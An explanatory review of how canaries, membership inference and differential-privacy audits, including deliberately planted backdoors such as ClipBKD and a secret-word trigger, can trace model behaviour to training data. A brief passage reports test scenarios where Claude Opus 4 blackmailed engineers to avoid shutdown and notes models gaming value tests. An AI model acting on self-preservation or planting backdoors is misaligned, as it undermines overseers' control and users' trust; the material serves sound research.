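# Canaries and privacy audits as tools for tracing how training data shapes model behaviour

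## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

A canary is an artificial record planted in a machine-learning model's training data to test how it affects the trained model. Privacy researchers use canaries to measure how much a training method leaks about its data. The same designs may also help with the wider problem of training data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. This is a practical problem for companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they often discover how the data they chose affected a model only after releasing it.

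OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's search for the reason ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the scoring rule used to train this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, and many appeared in the example answers used to train the later GPT-5.5.

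The explanation is probably right, but it rests on correlations. OpenAI did not report training a second model in the same way without the suspect reward, to compare how often goblins appeared. It did remove the reward and filter the data, but it also retired the personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

### How training shapes a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, and the log-probability of a string is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Loss is the negative log-probability, usually averaged over tokens, so a low loss means the model predicted the text well. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

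Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in stages. Pretraining lowers the model's loss on an enormous body of text. The dataset for Google's VaultGemma, for example, contains 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles. Developers call everything after this stage "post-training". Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller, chosen set, often conversations that show the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the data at this last stage is the model's own output, so a quirk that is rewarded can appear more often in the data for later training steps.

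Sometimes tracing a behaviour means only identifying the training stage it came from. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* revisits fictional test scenarios in which AI models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which Claude Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, or the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, saw the rate fall slightly and then level off, and concluded that the second explanation was largely correct. This narrows the search to pretraining, but the pretraining data can still contain trillions of tokens.

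### Influence as a comparison

The causal answer compares models trained with the data to models trained without it, everything else being equal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of a training example k as

I(k) = E[ B(model after the change to k) − B(actual model) ]

where B is a number that measures the behaviour and E is the average over the randomness of training and testing. Three choices hide in this formula: which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the data, and how to get from the changed data to a new model. For the goblins, someone might measure the share of answers with a creature in them, delete the Nerdy reward, and rerun reinforcement learning from the start.

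These choices affect the answer. Li and colleagues computed influence exactly for a small image classifier, so approximation error could not explain their results. Measuring influence by removing an example gave a different ranking of the most influential examples than measuring it by giving an example extra weight. So "which data caused this?" has no single answer until someone specifies all three choices.

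The data can also be a group of examples or a whole training stage. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, defines a group's influence by retraining the model without it. For a training stage, *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) goes back to the last copy of the model saved before that stage, skips the stage, and runs the next one with the same data and settings.

Such a comparison requires a second model trained without the data, but one model of each kind is not enough. Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. The variation can be large. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to answer a nonsense word with a secret one. Three runs with identical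 settings produced the secret word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

Asking the two models more questions does not solve this problem. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all the questions share one training run, so their errors are correlated. Only more runs can average out the random variation between runs, and the result then describes a training recipe. As *MAGIC* (2025) observes, standard attribution methods predict the average behaviour of retrained models, not how one particular model would have turned out.

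### Counterfactual memorization

The simplest formal version of the comparison asks how much a document's presence in training helps the model predict that same document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training documents, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of tokens in document x that this model predicts correctly. The averages are over the choice of subset and the randomness of training.

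For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300, so the same 400 models could be used to measure the effect of every document. Models that had seen a news item in capital letters predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not, giving it a score of 0.65. A formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.036, because hundreds of similar notices remained in the data when that one was left out. Training many models is hard to avoid. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models from one random split of the data gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect.

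The definition extends from memory to influence if M measures performance on some other text. Training on one news agency story about a book by the former Pope Benedict raised accuracy on a near-copy, which no model had trained on, by 12 percentage points. For most unseen texts, though, any single document had almost no influence. A broad habit is therefore hard to trace this way. If thousands of documents support it, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, even if deleting them all would remove it.

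### Guessing what was in the data

Membership inference starts from a trained model and guesses whether a given record was in its training data. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training set, as *Win-k* (2025) restates for language models, so the simplest method picks a loss threshold and flags records with lower loss as members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

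Stronger methods train many "reference models" with and without the record and check which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random record from the training data gets a higher membership score than a random record outside it; pure guessing gives 0.5. With 128 reference models per attack and ordinary training, which uses each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, only slightly better than guessing. For a smaller model, halving the data and training on it twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

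Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that an outsider who cannot retrain the model cannot know a membership test's false positive rate, because it depends on how models trained without the record would behave. Suppose that, by chance, half of the models trained without an article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1. A test that treats a low loss as proof of membership would be wrong for half of these models. Checking the test on other unseen articles would not reveal this if their loss is always 1.

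Their solution is to plant something random. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it, then later rank all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the top thousand. The test requires no retraining because the site chose the number at random. A top-thousand rank would show that the article reached the training data, but not how else the article affected the model.

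### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit in advance what any record does. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a set factor. Formally, a training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of outcomes O,

P[ A(D) in O ] ≤ e^ε · P[ A(D′) in O ] + δ

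Epsilon (ε) sets the factor, and a larger ε allows one record more influence. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates ε with a survey technique from 1965. A respondent flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and give the answer determined by the second flip. They give the true answer 75% of the time, three times as often as the false one, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

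The guarantee also limits membership inference. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives the equivalent statement in terms of the false positive rate FP and the false negative rate FN (the share of members that the test misses):

FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and FN + e^ε · FP ≥ 1 − δ

When δ is 0, adding the two inequalities shows that the average of the two error rates must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 2 that is 12%, so if a fair coin decided whether the record was included, no method can guess correctly more than about 88% of the time. At the same ε, a test that wrongly flags at most 5% of non-members can identify at most 37% of members. A privacy audit works backwards from these limits. If its guesses succeed more often than a given ε allows, the true ε is larger.

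Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, at ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. It performed similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count as separate records, even though the data could include the same document up to seven times.

"Any outcome" in the definition of differential privacy includes anything the finished model might do, from reciting a phone number to flattering its users. This matters for tracing behaviour because the guarantee covers dispositions as well as secrets. But it limits only the effect of *one* record. By the rule of group privacy, ε for one record becomes kε for k records changed together. Seven copies of a record at ε = 2 give a combined ε of 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^14, or over a million. The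 guarantee therefore puts no meaningful limit on how much a theme that runs through thousands of documents can shape the model.

### What data can leave in a model

A memorised string is the easiest trace to test for. VaultGemma's developers gave the model 50 tokens from a training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in roughly a million samples. A backdoor is a behaviour that training data has tied to a trigger, such as the secret word in Nautiyal's experiment. Someone who knows the trigger can test for the behaviour in seconds, but it stays hidden without the trigger and others may never see it.

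A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as with flattery or harmful advice, across many situations. An experimenter can't tell from a single prompt whether a model has a disposition, so they need many prompts and a rule for judging the answers. A value is a disposition about what the model treats as good or worth pursuing, and an observer can only infer it from the model's choices and statements.

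That inference is fragile because a model can score well on one test of a value by learning the test, as Anthropic's blackmail work illustrates. Training on examples of good conduct in scenarios much like the test cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same answers to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios, but in situations very different from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

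### The four parts of a canary design

Every canary design has a planted item, a random assignment, a test score and a comparison with chance. The planted item gives the experimenter a cause known in advance. Random assignment decides where the item goes, or whether it goes in at all, so that its placement is unrelated to anything else in the data. The test score measures the model's behaviour. The experimenter then compares that score with the one expected if the item had no effect, or no more effect than a claimed ε permits. The table lists these parts for the news site's number, Nautiyal's secret word, and a privacy audit of an image classifier from Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*.

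| | Number in a news article | Audit of an image classifier | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted item | A nine-digit number | Extra images, some with wrong labels | A bonus reward for answers that contain the word |
| Random assignment | Which number the article carries | A coin flip for each image: in or out | A random draw of the answers eligible for the bonus |
| Test score | Loss on the number | Loss on each image | Share of 20 test prompts that produce the word |
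| Comparison with chance | Rank among all possible numbers | Correct guesses, against the most that ε allows | Removal of equally many random answers |

In a closely matched earlier version of the secret-word experiment, Nautiyal removed the answers that had earned the bonus and retrained. The behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect in any run. In its goblin inquiry, OpenAI used the count of creature words as a test score and could compare the Nerdy personality with the rest of ChatGPT. But it had planted no item and assigned nothing at random, so any other difference between Nerdy and the rest of ChatGPT could also have caused the creature words.

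## Random secrets hidden in training text

The news site's nine-digit number comes from an older test of text-completion software. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) worried in *The Secret Sharer* that a model trained on many people's emails might reveal one user's social security number to another. They added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", its most likely continuation was the rest of the number. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset word for word.

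Checking whether the model completes the number gives only a yes or no, so it misses cases where training made the right number more probable but not the most probable. To measure this smaller effect, Carlini and colleagues ranked the secret against every alternative by probability.

### From rank to exposure

Researchers drew nine digits at random and planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training text. After training, they computed the probability the model assigned to this sentence and to the same sentence with each of the other 999,999,999 possible numbers. The planted number ranked first. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from it by one digit and had about a fifteenth of its probability.

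The secret's rank is its place in that list. To turn the rank into a score, Carlini and colleagues asked how much the model would help someone guess the secret. If there are N possible secrets, a person without the model needs about N/2 guesses on average. A person with the model can try the candidates in the order of its ranking, and so needs exactly r guesses, where r is the secret's rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of (N/2)/r. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂ N − log₂ r − 1, and dropping the constant gives the definition of exposure:

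exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

For a nine-digit secret, N is a billion, and a secret at rank 1 has an exposure of log₂ N, or about 29.9. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, in the middle of the list it is 1, and at the bottom it is 0. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves. The maximum depends on N, so a four-digit code can never score above 13.3, and exposures for secrets of different lengths are not directly comparable.

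Scoring a billion sentences is slow, so in most experiments Carlini and colleagues scored a sample, fitted a curve to it and estimated the rank from the curve. This estimate can overshoot the true maximum, which is why some of their exposure values are above 30. They also wrote a search program to recover secrets from the model's probabilities alone. With about a billion possible secrets, it always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when the estimate was below 31. Exposure therefore detects a secret's effect on the model long before this program can recover the secret.

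### Why the draw must be random

Even a model that never trained on the secret will give some numbers a higher probability than others. In the experiment above, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. These differences don't matter, because the experimenter drew the secret at random, independently of the model. As with the news site's number, the chance of a rank of k or better is k/N, so the chance of an exposure of at least e is 2^−e.

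Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that if a model has learned nothing about the secrets, their median exposure should be 1, their mean about 1.44, and a quarter of them should score above 2. These figures hold for any model and any training data, so an experimenter doesn't need to train other models for comparison.

Choosing the secret at random isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the news site's number, imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter", and that a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign the books' text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. A test based on rank would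 wrongly indicate that the books were in the data. The secret must therefore have no influence on the rest of the training data, which is easy to arrange for a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code but very hard for anything that people read and discuss.

Exposure also converts into a lower bound on ε. In Jagielski's derivation, an auditor plants many canaries and flags every string whose loss is below that of the median canary. This catches half of the canaries, a true positive rate of 0.5. If the median exposure is m, it also flags a share 2^−m of the strings that nobody planted. When δ is 0, differential privacy limits the ratio of these two rates to e^ε, so

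ε ≥ ln 2 · (m − 1)

A median exposure of 10 gives an ε of at least 6.2, before allowing for sampling error. If the auditor planted ten copies of each canary to make it easier to detect, group privacy requires dividing this bound by ten, which leaves a weaker lower bound of 0.62 for a single record.

### What the first canaries showed

*The Secret Sharer*'s largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted short sequences of random words between one and 10,000 times among billions of others. Single insertions had a negligible effect. Even 10,000 copies raised the exposure to only 10, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of the alternatives but still far too low for the search program to find it. The small news model fully memorised a nine-digit number that appeared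 in its data once, but it went through its data many times, while the email model was trained on each canary far less often.

Overtraining does not explain the small model's memorisation, and stopping early would not have prevented it. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training on a twentieth of the news data, so that the model would soon start to get worse on new text. Exposure rose while the model was still improving and stopped rising at about the point where its loss on new text was lowest.

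Differentially private training did prevent it. At ε = 0.65, the exposure of the planted number fell from 31 to 1.1, about the level expected by chance. More surprisingly, exposure was only 2.8 with so little noise that the proven ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. Either the proven bound greatly overstates the privacy loss from this training method or the canary was a poor test of it, and one experiment can't show which.

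### Canaries for large language models

Developers who planted random strings, known as canaries, in the training data of large language models reported very little memorisation, while outside researchers kept extracting real training text from such models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute this discrepancy to the choice of canaries. The outside researchers found whatever text was easiest to recover, but the developers' canaries were not the kind of text that a model memorises most easily.

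Panda and colleagues made 1,000 canaries, each an ordinary passage of text with a short secret at the end, usually a single token. They fine-tuned ten models on a set of conversations, scheduling the canaries so that each model trained on each one about once. They flagged canaries with low loss as members of the training data, using a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the true positive rate for three of the models.

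| Secret at the end of the canary | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 15.0% | 56.0% | 49.6% |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 19.2% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Token newly added to the vocabulary | 49.6% | 56.4% | 28.2% |

Rare tokens worked better than random ones in all ten models. Panda and colleagues got their headline improvement, from 4.2% to 49.6%, with tokens they invented for the purpose, but these did worse than random tokens in Llama.

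A language model stores each token as a row of numbers in a large table, called the embedding table, and training mostly adjusts the rows of tokens that occur in the data. A common token's row reflects many other sentences, so one canary barely changes it. If a token occurs only in the canary, the canary alone determines how its row changes. The model also gives such a token a very low probability before training on the canary, so the loss can fall a long way.

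The advantage carries over to pretraining, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found, but the rates depend a good deal on how the model is trained. For the figures in the table, fine-tuning scored the model only on the secret. When Panda and colleagues scored it on the whole passage, as pretraining does, the rate for new tokens in the Qwen model dropped from 49.6% to 13.2%, and the rate for random tokens dropped to under 1%.

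They then audited versions of GPT-2 trained with a proven ε of 4. Averaged over four set-ups, new-token canaries gave a lower bound on ε of 0.97, while random tokens gave 0.09. Replacing the ordinary passage before the secret with random tokens also raised the bound, in one comparison from 0.63 to 0.84. An ordinary passage already has natural continuations, which compete with the planted one.

Stranger canaries are not always easier to detect. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Their best canaries were odd but roughly grammatical emails that Gemma had generated at a high "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words come up more often.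 These were easier to detect than random tokens, rare pairs, filled-in templates or real emails. Random tokens gave a weak signal at fewer than 30 copies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a small add-on may be unable to learn text that is too different from what the model has already learned.

Panda and colleagues let LoRA change the embedding table as well as other weights. When they froze the table instead, the bound from new-token canaries fell from 0.74 to 0.05, so a canary that is ideal for one training method can be nearly useless for another.

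### The text around the secret

The passage before a secret can matter even more than the secret itself. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort customers' questions to a bank. They gave 64 of the training questions an invented customer name and a random four-digit code, and the model had to repeat both in its answer. One version of the data included the code in the question, while the other replaced it with the word "redacted". They then hid the code in every question and measured its exposure, which can be at most 13.29 for four digits.

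When the code had been hidden during training, the median exposure reached that maximum by 16 appearances. With the code visible, the median was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances, even though both models had trained on the same answers. The gap was even wider in a second experiment, on a model that reads screenshots. Four appearances were enough to reach the maximum with the code hidden, while the median was 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code visible.

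The model trained with visible codes had learned to copy them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the question, the model gave the new code every time in the banking task and 91% of the time in the screenshot task. Copying already brings the loss on the code close to zero, which leaves little training signal to link the code to the customer's name. When the screenshot showed the code in binary, or with its characters reversed and shifted along the alphabet, exposure was generally higher than for visible codes and lower than for hidden ones.

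Exposure also depended on when the canary appeared in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), eight appearances early in the banking data gave a median exposure of 3.68, while eight late ones gave 13.29. When the learning rate shrank towards zero, as is common in practice, early appearances gave the higher exposure, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones.

The canaries also interfered with one another, meaning that the effect of one depended on which others were present. Codes that appeared four times in the banking data had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When some of the other canaries appeared more often, the median for the four-time codes rose to the maximum. An auditor who plants canaries at several doses in one run to find the lowest dose that has a detectable effect could therefore be badly misled.

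A code that the model has not learned still has a median exposure of 1 by chance, so a high reading is still proof that the canary had an effect. But the experiments are a reason not to treat the size of the reading as a fixed property of the model or of the number of copies.

### Random strings that are already there

Planting a canary requires access to the data before training. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid this by using random strings already in the data. Programmers' discussions and code are full of hashes, which are random-looking strings of fixed length that a formula computes from a file. Shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses are similar. The method for generating each kind of string is public, so anyone can make as many new ones as they like. The real string and the new ones were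 equally likely to end up in the data, so a model that never trained on the real one would rank it higher only by chance.

Rossi and colleagues took 100 such identifiers from each of several parts of the training data of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and generated 127 alternatives for each identifier. If the models had not trained on the identifiers, their ranks among the alternatives would be spread evenly. The ranks were uneven enough to reject chance at the 1% level for every part that was in the training data, but never for the held-out data. The method relies on pooling many identifiers, since each one left only a faint trace. In the largest Pythia model, a real identifier scored above a freshly generated one only about 60% of the time on average, and for a popular question-and-answer site the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

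The same ranking can audit a privacy guarantee. If the guarantee covers swapping one string for another, the chance of picking the real string out of c candidates is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 32 candidates and ε = 2, an auditor can guess correctly at most 19% of the time, compared with 3% for blind guessing, so an auditor who is right much more often has shown that ε is larger than 2. Rossi and colleagues tried this on small Pythia models that they had fine-tuned privately on 197 identifiers from code repositories. Using more candidates tightened the bounds when ε was large but loosened them when it was small.

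An auditor who doesn't plant the strings has less control over the test. The fresh strings must have exactly the same format as the real ones, and when Rossi and colleagues generated them with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test flagged data the models had not been trained on. The auditor also can't choose how often a string appears or where. If other websites quote a hash, the model can learn it from them, which is a smaller version of the Harry Potter problem.

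### Are canaries like ordinary records?

People rarely write emails made of random digits, and they never use tokens that an auditor has just invented. Whether a model memorizes such strings may therefore not show whether it memorizes the records that people care about.

Auditors mostly accept that canaries differ from ordinary training data and say that the difference is deliberate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) write in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that "Privacy is not an average-case metric". They imagine a "name-and-shame" algorithm that reveals whether one particular person's record is in the data and nothing about anybody else. That person would lose all privacy, but in a test averaged over 50,000 records, the true positive rate would exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the algorithm would pass. Aerni and colleagues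 also re-examined five published methods for protecting image classifiers. When they used stronger attacks and measured only canaries that imitated the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations had.

This reply is sound for testing a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy covers every possible record, so a single violation is enough to disprove the guarantee, however odd the record. There is also some evidence that the danger extends beyond planted strings. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers. Of the ten secrets they measured, their search program recovered three.

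When an audit finds little, the canary may just have been a poor one, because the "worst case" in any audit is only the worst that someone has thought of so far. Random strings were the standard canary until Panda and colleagues found better ones, and a year later Mitchell and colleagues found even better ones for LoRA fine-tuning.

It also leaves open how much a model learns from ordinary records, which someone tracing a behaviour to its source usually needs to know. More realistic canaries are one way to find out, and Mitchell and colleagues note that they may do more to reassure users that data "like theirs" is safe. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) took realistic email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text leading up to it, and repeated them between one and 50 times in the fine-tuning data of four small models.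 Ten copies were enough for two of the models to reproduce at least half of the secrets when prompted with that text. A third model needed 50 copies, and the fourth, VaultGemma, never reached half. So even with realistic canaries, there is no single number of copies at which a secret becomes recoverable. Strong membership scores also did not reliably show which individual secrets a model would reproduce.

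Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their results do not calibrate the risk for natural records, and they list the choice of representative canaries as an open question. Their banking experiment shows that this choice can greatly change what an audit finds. In some real customer-service logs the account number will appear in both the question and the answer, and in others only in the answer. An auditor who plants canaries with the number in both places could find almost no memorisation in a model that has memorised every record with the number only in the answer.

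## Backdoors used to measure how private a training method is

Canaries can test whether a model has memorised a random number planted in text, but they can also teach a model a behaviour. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) planted backdoors in the training data of small classifiers and used the resulting behaviour to calculate a lower bound on ε. Their aim was to find out whether the standard method of private training leaks as much as its proof allows. The calculation works for any behaviour an experimenter can test, so it also shows how far a privacy guarantee limits the effect of training data on a model's dispositions.

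### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. Each step computes a gradient for each record in a random batch, which lists how the loss on that record would change if each parameter changed slightly. The step then averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A single record with a very large gradient can change the model a lot.

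Private gradient descent, known as DP-SGD, adds two operations. It clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C, and it adds random noise to the total:

new θ = θ − (η/b) · ( Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise ), where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here θ is the parameters, η the learning rate, b the batch size and ‖g‖ the length of a gradient. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where the developer chooses σ. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged. Clipping limits how far one record can move the model in a step, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to tell from chance.

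Each training step leaks a little information, so the proved ε depends on the noise, the number of steps and how often a record appears in a batch. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) notes that simply adding up the privacy loss from each step gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network. More careful calculations prove values below 10 for the same training. Even after this improvement, the true value might still have been much lower than the proved one, and an audit can put a limit on the difference.

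### From a yes-or-no test to a bound on ε

The auditor takes a clean dataset and makes a second version in which k records are replaced with planted ones. The auditor then trains many models on each dataset and gives every model the same yes-or-no test, such as whether it shows the backdoor. Let p₀ be the probability of a yes for models trained with the planted records, and p₁ the probability for models trained without them.

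Someone could turn one dataset into the other by swapping one record at a time, and each swap can change the chance of a yes by a factor of at most e^ε. After k swaps the factor is at most e^(kε), which is the rule of group privacy. When δ is 0, this means that p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p₁, and rearranging gives the bound:

ε ≥ ln(p₀/p₁) / k

The auditor may also count the models that fail the test, because the guarantee covers that outcome too. Suppose that one planted record raises the share of models that pass from 40% to 80%. The ratio is 2, so ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. But the share that fail falls from 60% to 20%, a ratio of 3, so ε is in fact at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

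In practice, the auditor knows only how many of the trained models produced a yes answer. If none of 500 clean models shows the backdoor, p₁ could be zero, which would make the bound infinite, but it could also be half a percent. Jagielski and colleagues handled this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with a count. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no yes answers in 500 models is (1 − p)^500. This chance falls to 0.5% when p is 1.054%, which the auditor takes as the upper limit for p₁. By the same reasoning, 500 yes answers out of 500 give a lower limit of 98.946% for p₀. Each limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so a bound that uses both holds with 99% confidence.

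With one planted record, these limits give ln(98.946/1.054) = 4.54. This is the highest lower bound on ε that a test using 500 models of each kind can establish at 99% confidence, even if the test never makes a mistake and the true ε is infinite.

The test also needs a threshold for how strong the behaviour must be to count as a yes. Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the same models would exaggerate the bound, so Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models of each kind to choose it and another 500 of each kind to calculate the bound. Training 2,000 models for one number was feasible because the models were tiny; the neural networks had layers only 32 neurons wide.

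### Why ordinary backdoors gave weak bounds

The usual way to plant a backdoor in an image classifier is to stamp a pattern on some training images and change their labels. Jagielski and colleagues put a white square, five pixels wide, in the corner of pictures of T-shirts and trousers from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Even when they clipped the gradients without adding noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, the lower bound on ε they obtained with this backdoor never exceeded 0.11.

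This kind of backdoor relies on large errors. The wrong label gives the planted image a high loss and therefore a long gradient, but clipping removes the extra length. Ordinary images also move the model in the direction of the shortened gradient, so its effect is lost in the normal variation.

Their new attack, ClipBKD, uses singular value decomposition to find a direction in which ordinary records hardly differ from one another. The auditor makes a record that lies along this direction, scales it to about the size of an ordinary record, gives it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and plants k copies. Clipping still shortens the gradient, but little else moves the model in that direction, so even a small change is detectable. The test compares the model's output on the planted record with its output on an input of all zeros. The attack depends on the data having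 such a direction. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that it worked less well on data that varied about equally in all directions.

Jagielski and colleagues compared ClipBKD with a simple form of membership inference, which flags a record as a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping histories, they trained a network with a proven ε of 4. ClipBKD gave a lower bound on ε of 0.46, and membership inference gave 0.04. Part of the difference is that membership inference measured the average leak from ordinary records, while ClipBKD used a record built to leak as much as possible. Across all their datasets and models, ClipBKD's bounds were between 2.5 and 1,500 times higher than those from membership inference.

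A bound of 0.46 is almost nine times below the proved value, but it was still informative. Earlier theorists had improved the proved value by a factor of more than 1,000, and the audit ruled out another improvement that large. A small reservation is that Jagielski and colleagues reported the best result from trying one, two, four and eight copies. These four chances to be wrong lower the guaranteed confidence from 99% to 96%.

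The bound also depended on the model's starting parameters, which are not a factor in the proof. Training normally starts from random parameters, but an auditor can start every model from the same ones. The table gives ClipBKD's bounds on Fashion-MNIST for a clipping length of 1.

| Proved ε | Bound with the same start for every model | Bound with the usual random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
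| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No noise, so no guarantee | 4.54 | 0.42 |

The models in the last row were trained with no formal privacy guarantee, and with a fixed start the test identified every one correctly. With random starts the bound fell to 0.42, because the models differed so much that the effect of the planted records was hard to see. Random starts may offer some real privacy, or a better test might detect the planted records despite them. For someone tracing a behaviour, a fixed start makes a small effect much easier to detect, but the result applies only to models that start from that point.

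### Dispositions count as outcomes of training

Differential privacy covers sets of possible trained models, including the set of models that pass a given yes-or-no test. The inequality behind the audit therefore also holds for tests of dispositions. For example, an experimenter could ask a language model 200 questions and record a yes if it flatters the user in more than half of its answers. Randomness in the wording of the answers doesn't matter, because the inequality also holds after averaging over that randomness.

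A test doesn't have to be yes-or-no either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved the same kind of limit for numerical scores. If δ is 0, the score is never negative and an attacker changes k records, the model's expected score can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^(kε). To raise the score by a factor of τ, the attacker must therefore change at least this many records:

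k ≥ ln(τ) / ε

Suppose that a model flatters in 1% of its answers, on average over training runs, and an attacker wants to raise this to 50%. This is a 50-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9. The attacker needs at least 40 records at ε = 0.1, but at least two at ε = 2.

A real attack may need to change far more records than the theoretical minimum. Ma and colleagues' attacks on small private models succeeded once they could change enough records, but fell short of what the theory allowed. They left open why the models were more resistant than the theory predicted.

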